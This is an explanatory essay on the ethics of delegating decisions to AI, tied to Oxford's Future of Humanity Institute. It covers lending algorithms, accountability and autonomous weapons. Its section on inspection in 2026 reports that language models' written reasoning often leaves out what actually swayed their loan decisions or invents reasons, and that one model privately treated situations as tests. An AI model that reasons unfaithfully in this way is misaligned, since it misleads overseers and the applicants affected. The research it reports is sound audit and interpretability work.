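# Ethical limits of relying on AI for decisions, in the work of the Future of Humanity Institute

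## The institute and the question of handing over decisions

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, including the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in November 2005, and the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Its members studied the ethics of relying on AI for decisions in several ways. Some were philosophers who asked who deserves blame when a machine kills the wrong person, while others studied insurers who relied too heavily on their risk models.

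### A centre without a programme on delegation

FHI started as a three-year project with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who was funding a set of new research institutes at Oxford. Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls only three salaried researchers besides the director in the first years, and about 40 staff at the peak, shortly before the pandemic. Funding rose sharply after the success of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that would far outthink people. The largest grant, £13.3 million, came from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2018. Two years later the institute's parent faculty, the Faculty of Philosophy, stopped it from hiring and raising funds, and in late 2023 the faculty declined to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Former staff told the journalist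 Tom Ough much the same for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, but one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also thought that FHI had done itself serious harm by being uncooperative.

Sandberg's history is an insider's account, and he writes in its preamble that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The institute's legacy is disputed. Oxford thanked it for an important contribution when announcing its closure. The student newspaper Cherwell, in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, quotes the philosopher Émile Torres calling the institute's work a "noxious ideology". *The toxic ideology of longtermism* attacks, on philosophical grounds, the priority that many people around FHI gave to the far future.

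FHI never had a programme on delegating decisions to machines. The way Bostrom ran the institute partly explains this. Plans and hierarchy mattered little, researchers could set up their own subgroups, and a topic got attention when somebody chose it, but nobody chose delegation as a whole. The goals that the institute published between 2005 and 2020, which Sandberg reprints, cover radical change, big-picture questions and a flourishing future, but not who or what should make decisions. Delegation is also not among the dozen headings in the institute's own list of its key papers.

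Four strands of research nevertheless dealt with parts of the question. Philosophers of AI, among them Vincent Müller, who organised much of the institute's conference work, examined what standards a machine must meet and who is to blame when it fails. The insurer Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 to study the dangers of insurers all relying on similar catastrophe models. Work on technical AI safety grew after FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Researchers in this area looked for ways to build machines that people can interrupt and correct, or that learn what people value.

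AI governance came last, in 2017, with Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics. His programme grew into FHI's largest team, and its work included making the companies that build AI accountable for it. In 2021 the team left to become an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says the team wanted to escape the faculty's restrictions. Dafoe was also about to take a senior post at the AI company DeepMind, and Oxford would not let him hold both that and his university post.

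This research is easy to credit wrongly because FHI had associates, visitors and co-authors in many places. Sandberg acknowledges that people outside the institute did much to build the fields it became known for. Work is FHI's own if its authors held posts there when they wrote it, as Eric Drexler did when he wrote *Reframing Superintelligence*, technical report 2019-1 in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*. It is joint work if only some of its authors were FHI members. A clear example is the Amlin project's white paper, which had 30 academics and practitioners as contributors, including regulators, brokers and firms that sell the models, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015). Later work includes what former members wrote after they left, even if it continued an argument they had begun at FHI,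 and everything GovAI has published since it became independent. The institute's list of key papers also includes three that Bostrom wrote before it existed, labelled "pre-FHI".

### Degrees of delegation

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting its output wholly or partly determine an outcome that a person would otherwise have decided. Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan, and the bank's software, trained on the records of past borrowers, estimates a 12% chance that she will fail to repay. The bank can use that estimate in at least four ways.

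| What the system does | What the loan officer does | What happens if the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Informs: shows the 12% estimate | Weighs it with the rest of the file and decides | The application waits |
| Recommends: shows "refuse" | Accepts or rejects the recommendation | The application waits |
| Decides unless the officer overrules it: queues a refusal letter for the next morning | Can stop the letter | The refusal goes out |
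| Decides alone: sends the refusal at once | Has no part in the case | The refusal goes out |

Informing and recommending are forms of decision support, in which the system supplies information or a recommendation and a person makes the decision. When the refusal goes out unless the officer steps in, the bank has delegated the decision but kept human oversight, which means a person can monitor, correct or stop what the system does. "The system decides" is shorthand here for the system's output taking effect without a further human act.

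The largest step is from recommending to deciding unless overruled, because it changes what happens when the officer isn't paying attention. If the system only recommends, a distracted officer leaves the woman waiting, but if it decides and the officer only checks a queue of its letters, the same distraction means she is refused.

Official job descriptions can hide where a bank stands on this scale. An officer who has ninety seconds for each file and accepts every recommendation has in practice handed over the decision. Even at the far end of the scale, people at the bank chose which past loans the software would learn from and set the cut-off for refusal at 10%. If they had set it at 15%, the woman would have her loan. A bank can let software decide each case while people still set the policy. It can also provide oversight after the decision by letting applicants ask for a person to review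 it.

### Responsibility, blame, liability and accountability

Suppose the refusal was a mistake. A credit agency had merged the woman's record with that of a stranger with the same name, the software used the merged record, and the officer, who saw only the word "refuse", signed the letter. When she asks who is responsible, she could be asking about at least five different things.

Causal responsibility is a matter of what brought the refusal about. The list is long: the clerk or program that merged the records, the software, the manager who bought it, the officer who signed. Moral responsibility is narrower, since it belongs only to agents whose conduct it makes sense to praise or blame. The software is a cause, but most philosophers would drop it at this point. Theodore Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports the argument of Luciano Floridi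 and J. W. Sanders that present and near-term AI, like an animal, lacks the intentional states that responsibility requires. (Lechterman was a philosopher at Oxford, but the chapter gives no FHI affiliation.)

Blameworthiness is narrower still, because a person can be responsible for an act and have an excuse. Lechterman gives the example of a victim of long psychological trauma who commits a crime. The act was theirs and they meant it, but it would be unfair to blame them fully. Similarly, the loan officer signed freely but doesn't deserve blame if the bank gave its officers no way to see the underlying record. The officer would lose that excuse if they had seen that the file listed a mortgage in a city where the woman had never lived, and signed anyway.

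Legal liability depends on what the law lets a court or regulator impose, and it does not always match blame. A legal system may require the bank to compensate the woman for a supplier's error that nobody at the bank could have caught. It may also offer her no remedy against an officer who was careless but broke no rule.

Accountability is the obligation to explain a decision to others and to face consequences for it. Philosophers disagree about how it relates to responsibility. On one prominent view, which Lechterman traces to Gary Watson, people can be accountable only for things they are responsible for. Helen Nissenbaum, in a 1996 study of computing, held that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or machines do, even when they are not responsible for it. Nissenbaum's view fits the bank's case better, because the bank owes the woman an explanation whether or not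 anyone on its staff did wrong. Floridi and Sanders go further, calling the software itself accountable because people can modify or delete it. That stretches the word too far if accountability includes a duty to explain, since deleting the program would not explain why the woman was refused.

It also matters who is owed an account. Lechterman takes from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron a distinction between agent accountability, which someone owes to the party that gave them a task, and forensic accountability, which concerns wrongdoing judged by general moral and legal standards. Two people who disagree about whether an institution is accountable can both be right if they mean different kinds. The software team may report scrupulously to the bank's directors every month on how many borrowers defaulted, while the woman cannot get a reply to her letter. Lechterman's example is the World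 Bank, which the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane found to be remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect.

Accountability has a limit even when it works well. An explanation lets others check a decision against a standard, but somebody has to set the standard first. The bank may show that it applied its 10% cut-off correctly in every case without showing that 10% was fair.

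### The worries, and the case for delegating anyway

One basic worry is that nobody will answer for the decision. The officer points to the software, the bank points to the vendor, and the vendor points to the bank's own lending records, which the software learned from, each with some justification. Lechterman argues that accountability requires agreement on who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standard, and that whoever owes the account must be able to give it. Spreading a decision over many people and a machine puts both conditions at risk. If no one can reconstruct how the software arrived at 12%, the bank cannot explain the refusal even if it wants to. The bank also cannot hand this duty to the software, because a system that its own designers and operators cannot hold to account cannot be accountable to applicants either. Philosophers have raised a harder version of this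 worry, called the responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and it would be wrong to hold any person responsible.

The other worry is that people stop using their own judgment. After several hundred sound recommendations, reading the whole file starts to seem like a waste of time, and people get worse at it. Amlin's *(Re)insurance Decision-Makers Are Over-reliant, on “Autopilot,” Overly Trusting of Models* (2015) made this complaint about insurers, but it is a press release and doesn't measure how common the habit was.

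The two worries make each other worse. Keeping an officer who can overrule the software is an obvious way for the bank to make sure somebody answers for a refusal. But if the officer has stopped judging the cases, the software still decides them, and the officer just signs off and takes the blame.

There is still a serious case for delegating decisions to AI, because human judgement is slow, biased and inconsistent. An officer may need an hour for a file that software scores in a second. The officer may also favour applicants who talk like friends, or refuse on a Friday afternoon an application that would have passed on Monday morning. FHI took such doubts about human judgement seriously. In 2006 it helped to start the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and Sandberg lists among the institute's research questions how severely cognitive bias keeps people from doing the right thing. Lechterman, who has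 much to say about the dangers of AI, grants that it may diagnose diseases and predict the weather faster and more accurately than people using traditional methods. He also recognises that such systems are both valuable and dangerous because they can reach results that nobody directed or foresaw.

The strength of the argument depends on how the software compares with the bank's actual officers. Software that learned from those officers' past decisions can reproduce their prejudices, so it is not necessarily less biased. Its consistency also has drawbacks. A moody officer wrongs only some of the applicants in the same position, and someone refused by one officer can try another branch, whereas flawed software refuses all of them at every bank that bought it. A lender can check part of the comparison by tracking which borrowers repaid, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would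 have done so.

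## What an algorithm must offer before it takes over a human role

A bank can learn only part of what it needs to know about its lending software from repayment records, so it needs other grounds for trusting the software with decisions. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) based those grounds on the human role, arguing that an algorithm that takes over a job should meet the same expectations society has of a person who does it. Bostrom was running FHI at the time, and the published chapter lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

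Most machines pose new engineering problems but no new ethical ones. "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" says that designing a robot arm that won't crush bystanders is no more morally fraught than designing a flame-retardant sofa. The paper argues that this changes when software does mental work with a social side, such as deciding who gets a loan, because "the AI algorithm inherits the social requirements" of that work.

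### The mortgage case

Their example is a bank that uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm never receives the applicants' race, and that it adopted the algorithm partly for this reason. But the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. In a test with ten genuine applicants whom a panel of human judges considers equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

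The bank's defence fails because other facts in an applicant's file can stand in for race. In a segregated city, an address reveals a good deal about a person's race, and a first name may too. An algorithm that learns from past loans will use any such fact that helped predict their results, even if nobody intended it to.

The ten applications show that the pattern isn't luck. If five of the applicants are white and five are black, software picking five at random would have a 1 in 252 chance of picking exactly the five white ones. But the result has several possible explanations. The software may be using addresses as a stand-in for race. It may be using some fact that does predict repayment and is less common among the black applicants. Or the panel may have missed a difference between the files. These explanations call for different remedies, and perhaps different verdicts, but a list of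 acceptances and refusals isn't enough to determine which is correct.

An auditor's options then depend on the type of algorithm. A decision tree is a series of simple questions that a person can read from top to bottom. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an auditor who discovers that the tree uses the past addresses of people from very poor areas. A neural network spreads what it has learned over a huge number of numerical weights, and no single weight means "address". Finding out why, or even how, it sorts applicants by race may be "nearly impossible".

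Fifteen years later, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of the ten-applicant test in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications that American lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each application to four language models twice, once as filed and once with the neighbourhood's figures replaced by those of a mostly White area of the same city with a similar income level. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. Three of the four models refused the original version more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered versions.

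A careful bank would probably see smaller gaps. The models got no credit scores, so they had little else to go on, and they were given the exact share of minority residents in the neighbourhood, which a cautious bank would leave out. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) supports the worry about applications with little financial information. In simulated applications that stated race outright, the interest rates that models recommended generally differed less by race when the prompt held more of that information. The four models in the larger test were also small, and lenders are more likely to use bigger ones. Even so, the test shows that race can sway a decision when nobody has stated the applicant's race. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably narrow the gaps. It cut one model's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points and raised another's from 4.1 to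 4.6.

### What each requirement protects

Transparency to inspection helps people find an algorithm's mistakes and get them corrected. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a case without it, in which no bank in the world will approve your apparently excellent loan application and nobody can find out why, even in principle.

Publishing the software doesn't guarantee transparency, because an applicant can inspect a file of several billion weights and learn nothing from it. A stated reason can be just as useless. Agarwal and colleagues also had their models choose reasons for each refusal from the nine codes that American lenders use. One model, Mistral, refused the original and altered versions of applications at nearly the same rate. But among the New York applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods that it refused in both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and only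 7.7% of the altered ones. An applicant who is told that her debts are too high can pay them down or show that the figure is wrong, but she can do neither if the reason is "Other".

Predictability protects people who need to plan. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare it to the legal principle of stare decisis, under which judges follow past rulings whenever possible. They argue that the law exists partly to be predictable, not only to reach the best result in each case, though an engineer may find it perverse to tie the future to the past while methods keep improving. People can write contracts because they know how a court will apply them, and they arrange their lives around rules they expect to last. A bank that retrains its lending software every month takes away this predictability. Someone it refused in January for having too much debt might spend the year paying it off, then find in December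 that the new version gives more weight to how long he has held his job.

The comparison with precedent is limited. Courts publish their reasons along with their rulings, so lawyers can work out how a court will probably treat a new kind of case. A list of past loan decisions gives them much less to reason from. Precedent can also preserve bad rules. If the mortgage algorithm always turned down black applicants, they could predict its decisions but would still have good reason to sue.

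Robustness against manipulation protects everyone else from people who cheat. The chapter's example is a vision system that scans airline luggage, which an attacker might defeat by finding a shape that hides a pistol when packed next to it. High accuracy on ordinary suitcases offers little protection, because the attacker looks for the rare suitcase that fools the scanner. In lending, applicants may only need to change their writing style. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found that two models approved loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the wording was more formal. Robustness is in tension with predictability, because applicants who know exactly what the software rewards can supply it without becoming more likely to repay.

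People also need to be able to find somebody who is responsible and can put things right. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that bureaucrats often hide behind procedures that spread responsibility so widely that no one person is to blame. They expect the "provably disinterested judgment" of a machine to make an even better hiding place. (Whether anyone deserves blame for a malfunction is a further question.)

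Giving staff the power to overrule the machine doesn't solve this, because using that power can hurt their careers. Suppose a loan officer thinks the software is wrong to refuse someone. If the officer approves the loan, nobody notices when the borrower repays, but the officer is blamed if the borrower defaults. Letting the refusal stand carries no such risk, because a mistaken refusal never comes to light. Even an officer who is 90% sure of being right therefore has a selfish reason not to intervene. The bank could weaken that reason by examining the refusals that officers leave in place as strictly as the ones they overturn.

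The chapter adds auditability, incorruptibility and "a tendency to not make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration", and it presents the whole list as a small sample. It does not rank the requirements, which is a gap because they conflict. Which ones should take priority depends partly on the role. An airport needs a scanner that resists manipulation, so it has good reason not to tell passengers how the scanner works, whereas a lender owes applicants reasons for its decisions even if a few of them will exploit what they learn.

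### When nobody can list the behaviour in advance

The software discussed so far has had one job. The designers of an ordinary machine can anticipate what might happen inside it and make each event harmless. A toaster's designer, for example, thinks about bread and a heating element. Nothing inside the toaster represents its purpose, so cloth put in it may catch fire.

The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not have stored a good move for every position, because there are far too many positions. Even if they could have, a machine that played whatever they thought best would have played no better than they did, and they were not world champions. To get superhuman moves, they had to give up predicting individual moves. They could still predict that Deep Blue's games would tend to end in a win, because it searched for moves that led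 towards one.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that safety is much harder to verify in a general system, one that works across thousands of situations, including some that no human has met. Its designers cannot describe good behaviour action by action, so they have to describe it by its distant results, with a formula such as "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans". This works only if the system can work out the consequences of its own actions, which a toaster, for example, cannot do. Because engineers can no longer verify that the system behaves safely in every setting, they must verify which outcomes its computations select for.

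Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the engineer's awkward position to that of someone who promises that an aeroplane is very safe while admitting they have no idea how it will fly. They want a procedure that certifies a system as safe only if it is, so that people can tell a justified assurance from wishful thinking, but they do not supply one.

The chess example also makes the task look easier than it is. The rules of chess define a win exactly, and Deep Blue's makers could let it lose practice games without harming anyone, whereas harm to humans has no exact definition, and a general system may meet the situation that matters most only once. If the designers cannot foresee the system's particular decisions, the people applying to it certainly can't, so it fails the predictability requirement unless someone constrains it with fixed rules. For example, a bank could publish a debt limit and guarantee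 that it will not reject anyone below that limit because of debt.

### Must a bank refuse an accurate but opaque system?

Suppose a readable decision tree wrongly refuses 800 of every 10,000 mortgage applicants who would have repaid, and a neural network wrongly refuses 600. Insisting on the tree would deny mortgages to 200 more people, who could fairly ask what they gained in return. In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee nevertheless held that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions, even if this means delay. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask only that designers consider every criterion that applies to people in the same role, without treating any one of them as an absolute requirement.

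The best argument for strictness is that a total may not show who bears the errors. If most of the 600 live in the same few districts, the network may do those districts more harm than the tree did. The figure of 600 would also be hard to establish without repayment records for refused applicants.

Accuracy is enough reason to rely on an opaque system when the outcome of every case is soon known and nobody is owed an explanation. Weather forecasting meets these conditions, but mortgage lending doesn't. The bank can still get some of the benefit of the neural network's accuracy by using it to pick out applicants whom the decision tree may have wrongly refused, and having staff review those files. Every refusal would still rest on grounds that people can read.

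### Are people any easier to read?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that demands for transparency hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer may warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds, then explain the decision by the applicant's income and sincerely believe that explanation. Zerilli and colleagues favour a right to an explanation, but think that machines should give the sort that people give, which identifies the factors that mattered most without describing the internal workings. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a suggestion by the researcher Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that opaque machines bother us more than opaque people do because we wrongly believe that we understand how other people decide.

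The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people are opaque but thinks their opacity is safer than AI's. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar surroundings, so we know roughly what range of decisions to expect from a loan officer, even if we can't see how the officer reasons. AI systems learn from very different data, have different goals and change fast. Hill's extreme example is Bostrom's fear of a machine that turns the universe into paper clips because that is one way to fulfil its instructions, something no human official would do. His more ordinary example is discrimination. He argues that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while AI may create new forms of racism and new ways to hide it.

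The lending experiments support Hill's point about variety. In the test by Agarwal and colleagues, three models were harsher on minority neighbourhoods and the fourth was almost even-handed. Arcuschin and colleagues found hidden effects in loan decisions that mostly favoured women and minority applicants. The set-ups differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but a bank that knew how one of these models treats applicants could not safely infer how another would treat them.

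Software may be harder to understand than a loan officer, but it is far easier to test, which is a good argument in its defence. Researchers can give a model the same application thousands of times with one detail changed, whereas an officer would soon notice. But this is also a reason to ask more of a bank that uses software, because the bank can run checks that it could never run on its staff, and one faulty program affects many more cases than one prejudiced officer. This double standard is fair as long as it requires thorough testing rather than a complete explanation of how the software works. Nobody can give such an explanation for a person, or yet for a large neural network.

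### How far inspection reaches in 2026

Many of the newest systems are language models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this reasoning showed how the model reached its answer, much of the difficulty with neural networks in the mortgage case would disappear. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for this. In the case of a loan, the written reasoning would have to be sufficient to determine the decision. It would also have to be complete, including everything in the file that influenced the decision, and necessary, so that changing the reasoning changes the decision. If it isn't necessary, the model may be deciding directly from the file without using the reasoning it wrote.

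Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is complete by slipping a hint into a question. If the hint changes the answer and the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is incomplete. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews such tests and reports that models frequently fail them. Planted hints are artificial, but *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning was often unfaithful in natural settings too. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) explains a different test, in which the researcher changes the factor the model gave as decisive. If the model cited an applicant's debt, the researcher changes the debt and checks whether the decision changes too.

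Arcuschin and colleagues looked for influences on language models' decisions that nobody had planted or guessed. They used a language model to suggest features of an application that might matter, such as gender, tone or religion, and then made paired versions of up to 2,500 synthetic loan files that differed only in that feature. They flagged a feature if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and appeared in the model's reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. All seven models they tested had such hidden influences in at least one of three tasks: lending, hiring and university admissions.

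In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 reached opposite decisions on two loan applications that differed by a single sentence about religion. It treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable problem when explaining the refusal, but as outweighed by other strengths when explaining the approval. Across the whole set, applicants from minority religions got approval 3.7 percentage points more often. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped, so an officer who read only its reasoning would usually have had no hint of the influence. The effects in lending were small, between about 1.5 and 6 points, and some altered files may have differed in more than the intended feature. An unmentioned influence also isn't always unfair.

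Models also generate reasons that have no basis in the file. In the test by Agarwal and colleagues, the files contained no credit history, yet a finance-adapted model listed it as a reason in 57.9% of the Illinois refusals for Hispanic neighbourhoods, and in 49.6% when the same applications carried a White neighbourhood's figures.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that a model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to get the answer right. Assessing a loan file with half a dozen figures may be too easy to require written reasoning. Harder problems should reveal more, but newer models can solve more of them without writing anything down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than the company's earlier models. He adds that OpenAI found the reasoning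 of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning, which seemed to make neural networks readable, may therefore become a less reliable guide to them as they improve.

The remaining option is to look inside the model. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) illustrates what this can and cannot do. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. The approval rates were almost identical, 27.13% and 27.27%, so the model would pass an audit of its decisions. Inside the model, however, activity differed between the two groups of names, and the difference grew through nearly all of the layers. When the researchers added an amplified copy of this difference to the activity for approved White-named applicants,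 nearly all of the approvals became refusals.

This shows that the model keeps information about race in a form that can decide a case, so the bank's claim of blindness would be false even though its figures showed no disparity. It doesn't show that race affects the model's ordinary decisions, which were even, and the effect appeared under strong amplification. The effect was also lopsided, and in another model, Qwen2.5, it ran in the opposite direction. Tripathy and Buckmann tried to locate the information with a standard tool that breaks internal activity into separate readable features, but they found no feature for race, so an auditor could learn that the information was there without being able to locate it.

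Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns a snapshot of internal activity into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone, so a description that leaves out too much scores badly. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests without saying so in its written output. The researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods, and did, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions.

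In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models towards directly useful problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). A year later Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully and now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months. To monitor its models, Anthropic already uses tools that turn their internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now, an engineer who had to certify what a general system is trying to do would have useful clues but no procedure of the kind that Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked for.

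## Who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

Much of the philosophical debate about blame for what machines do concerns autonomous weapons, because a mistaken killing, unlike a bank's mistaken loan refusal, cannot be reversed. These weapons can find, choose and attack a target without further human action after launch, like the bank's software when it sends out refusals with no officer involved. People still set the weapon's mission. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the example of a weapon programmed to destroy enemy tanks. It will attack only tanks, but its programmers can hardly predict which tank it will attack, or when and where.

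In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defend the use of some autonomous weapons. The byline lists Simpson at the University of Oxford and Müller at Anatolia College/ACT in Greece. Müller was also on FHI's team, but nothing in the paper connects Simpson with the institute, so the paper is at most partly FHI's work. For other moral objections to killer robots, the paper refers readers to Müller's chapter "Autonomous Killer Robots are Probably Good News".

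### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. A machine that learns adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, so its builders cannot fully predict what it will do. Matthias argued that in such cases there may be no person responsible for the machine's actions.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in 2007. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The aircraft has reasons, but they could not justify the attack. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should be tried instead, and rejects all three candidates.

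If the designers succeed in building a machine that learns from experience and acts in ways they did not script, they can no longer control or predict its behaviour, so Sparrow thinks it would be wrong to hold them responsible. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. Sparrow compares the commander to an officer whose subordinate disobeys an order, since officers answer for the orders they give but not for soldiers' disobedience. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer or have its desires frustrated. A machine complex enough for that would probably be a full moral agent whose life mattered too, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put such a life at risk.

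The argument also needs the premise that killing in war is permissible only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins recall an objection to it that two of them raised earlier. If the machines never made a mistake, it is hard to see why it would matter that nobody could answer for one. Leveringhaus points out that many philosophers judge a killing mainly by its target. On their view, a soldier who poses an unjust threat is liable to attack, whether or not anyone can later answer for the attack.

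Sparrow's responsibility gap appears only at a middle level of autonomy. The people who operate a simple machine are responsible for what it does, and a full moral agent is responsible for itself. Between the two, Sparrow sees a grey area where an agent acts for reasons well enough that the people in charge of it are not to blame, but not well enough to be blamed itself. He places most teenagers in this area, and thinks that one of the wrongs of using child soldiers is that nobody is responsible for the killings they commit.

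### What child soldiers show

Simpson and Müller accept that gaps in moral responsibility exist. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger, in Britain. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen this, nobody was fully morally responsible for his death.

Simpson and Müller deny that the same is true of child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children, armed them and led them into attacks in which unjust killings were likely and even intended. In their view, the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible. Giving a dangerous tool to someone who is not competent to use it is negligent even if the task itself is permissible. Someone who lets a learner drive off alone is responsible for the crash, however nearly competent the learner was.

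Simpson and Müller conclude that nearly autonomous robots don't excuse the people who deploy them either, and that the blame will usually reach senior officers and politicians. Leveringhaus similarly argues that the people who launch such a weapon cannot know exactly what it will do, but know that it may behave unexpectedly and choose to expose everyone in the area to that risk.

This is a good answer to Sparrow when the deployment was careless. But suppose an army tests a robot thoroughly, has excellent reason to trust it, and deploys it in a suitable place. The robot then mistakes a family's van for an armoured vehicle and destroys it. The army was not negligent, so the comparison with Kony doesn't apply. For cases like this, Simpson and Müller turn to the ethics of engineering.

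### Bridges, drugs and the tolerance level

No engineer can make a bridge that never fails, but society can require a certain degree of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call the bridge's tolerance level. Setting this level means weighing the cost of building the bridge against its value, the harm its failure would do, and who would suffer that harm. The level might require the bridge to stand for 100 years, in temperatures from −20 to 50 °C, under vehicles of up to 5 tons.

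If a driver takes a 7-ton truck across the bridge and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and the official who inspected the work probably is too. But the cause may also be a flood expected once in 300 years. If the money needed to build for such a flood could have done more good elsewhere, the deaths may be nobody's fault.

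Drugs introduce a complication, because a single bad outcome doesn't show whether a drug is as safe as it should be. Simpson and Müller use the example of the malaria drug Mefloquine, which can cause hallucinations. Suppose that no more than 1 patient in 1,000 ought to suffer them. When a patient called Andy hallucinates, only the figures for all patients can show whether the drug meets that standard. Unlike the flood, Andy's hallucinations are still someone's responsibility in one sense, because the company sold a product that it knew could do serious harm. It may owe him compensation, but it does not deserve blame if the drug is as safe as morality requires.

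Simpson and Müller use the term "blameworthiness gap" for cases where somebody may be responsible for the harm and owe compensation for it, yet nobody did anything wrong. They divide the duties for autonomous weapons in the same way as for bridges.

| Who | Duty | When they deserve blame |
|---|---|---|
| Public authorities | Set the tolerance level, test each type of weapon and license it | They failed to regulate, and the robot killed someone it should have spared |
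| Engineers | Build the robot to the tolerance level | It malfunctioned because they did not |
| Commanders | Use it only in the conditions it was licensed for | They sent it outside those conditions |

Suppose the tolerance level allows a robot to attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, a figure Simpson and Müller use only as an illustration. If the authorities, engineers and commanders have all done their duty, nobody deserves blame for that one attack.

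This conclusion needs a defence because the victim had done nothing to lose the right not to be attacked. Simpson and Müller borrow a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson between violating a right, which is wrong, and infringing it, which can be permissible. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one infringes that worker's right but, on the usual view, does not violate it. Whether a robot's mistakes can be mere infringements depends on whether morality allows it any failures.

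### Why a smaller total is not enough

The case for allowing no failures is that robots seem to move danger from soldiers to civilians. If country B sends robots to fight in country A, B's soldiers are safe, while A's civilians face a new risk of death that they never agreed to and that seems to bring them no benefit. Simpson and Müller compare this to the world of *The Wind in the Willows* if only Toads had cars and all the other animals walked. Whenever a car hit a pedestrian, someone would be to blame, usually a Toad.

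They make the objection precise with an example from the philosopher James Lenman and add two policies of their own. In a population of 20 million, each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying if the government does nothing.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
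| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

Policy F saves nine more lives than E but puts a million people at five times their original risk, raising the expected deaths among them from two to ten. They can object that the government is endangering them to benefit others. Lenman holds that anyone who imposes a risk must take all reasonable precautions and be able to justify them to each person affected by that person's own reasons. Policy F fails this test because fewer deaths nationwide give these million people no reason to accept it.

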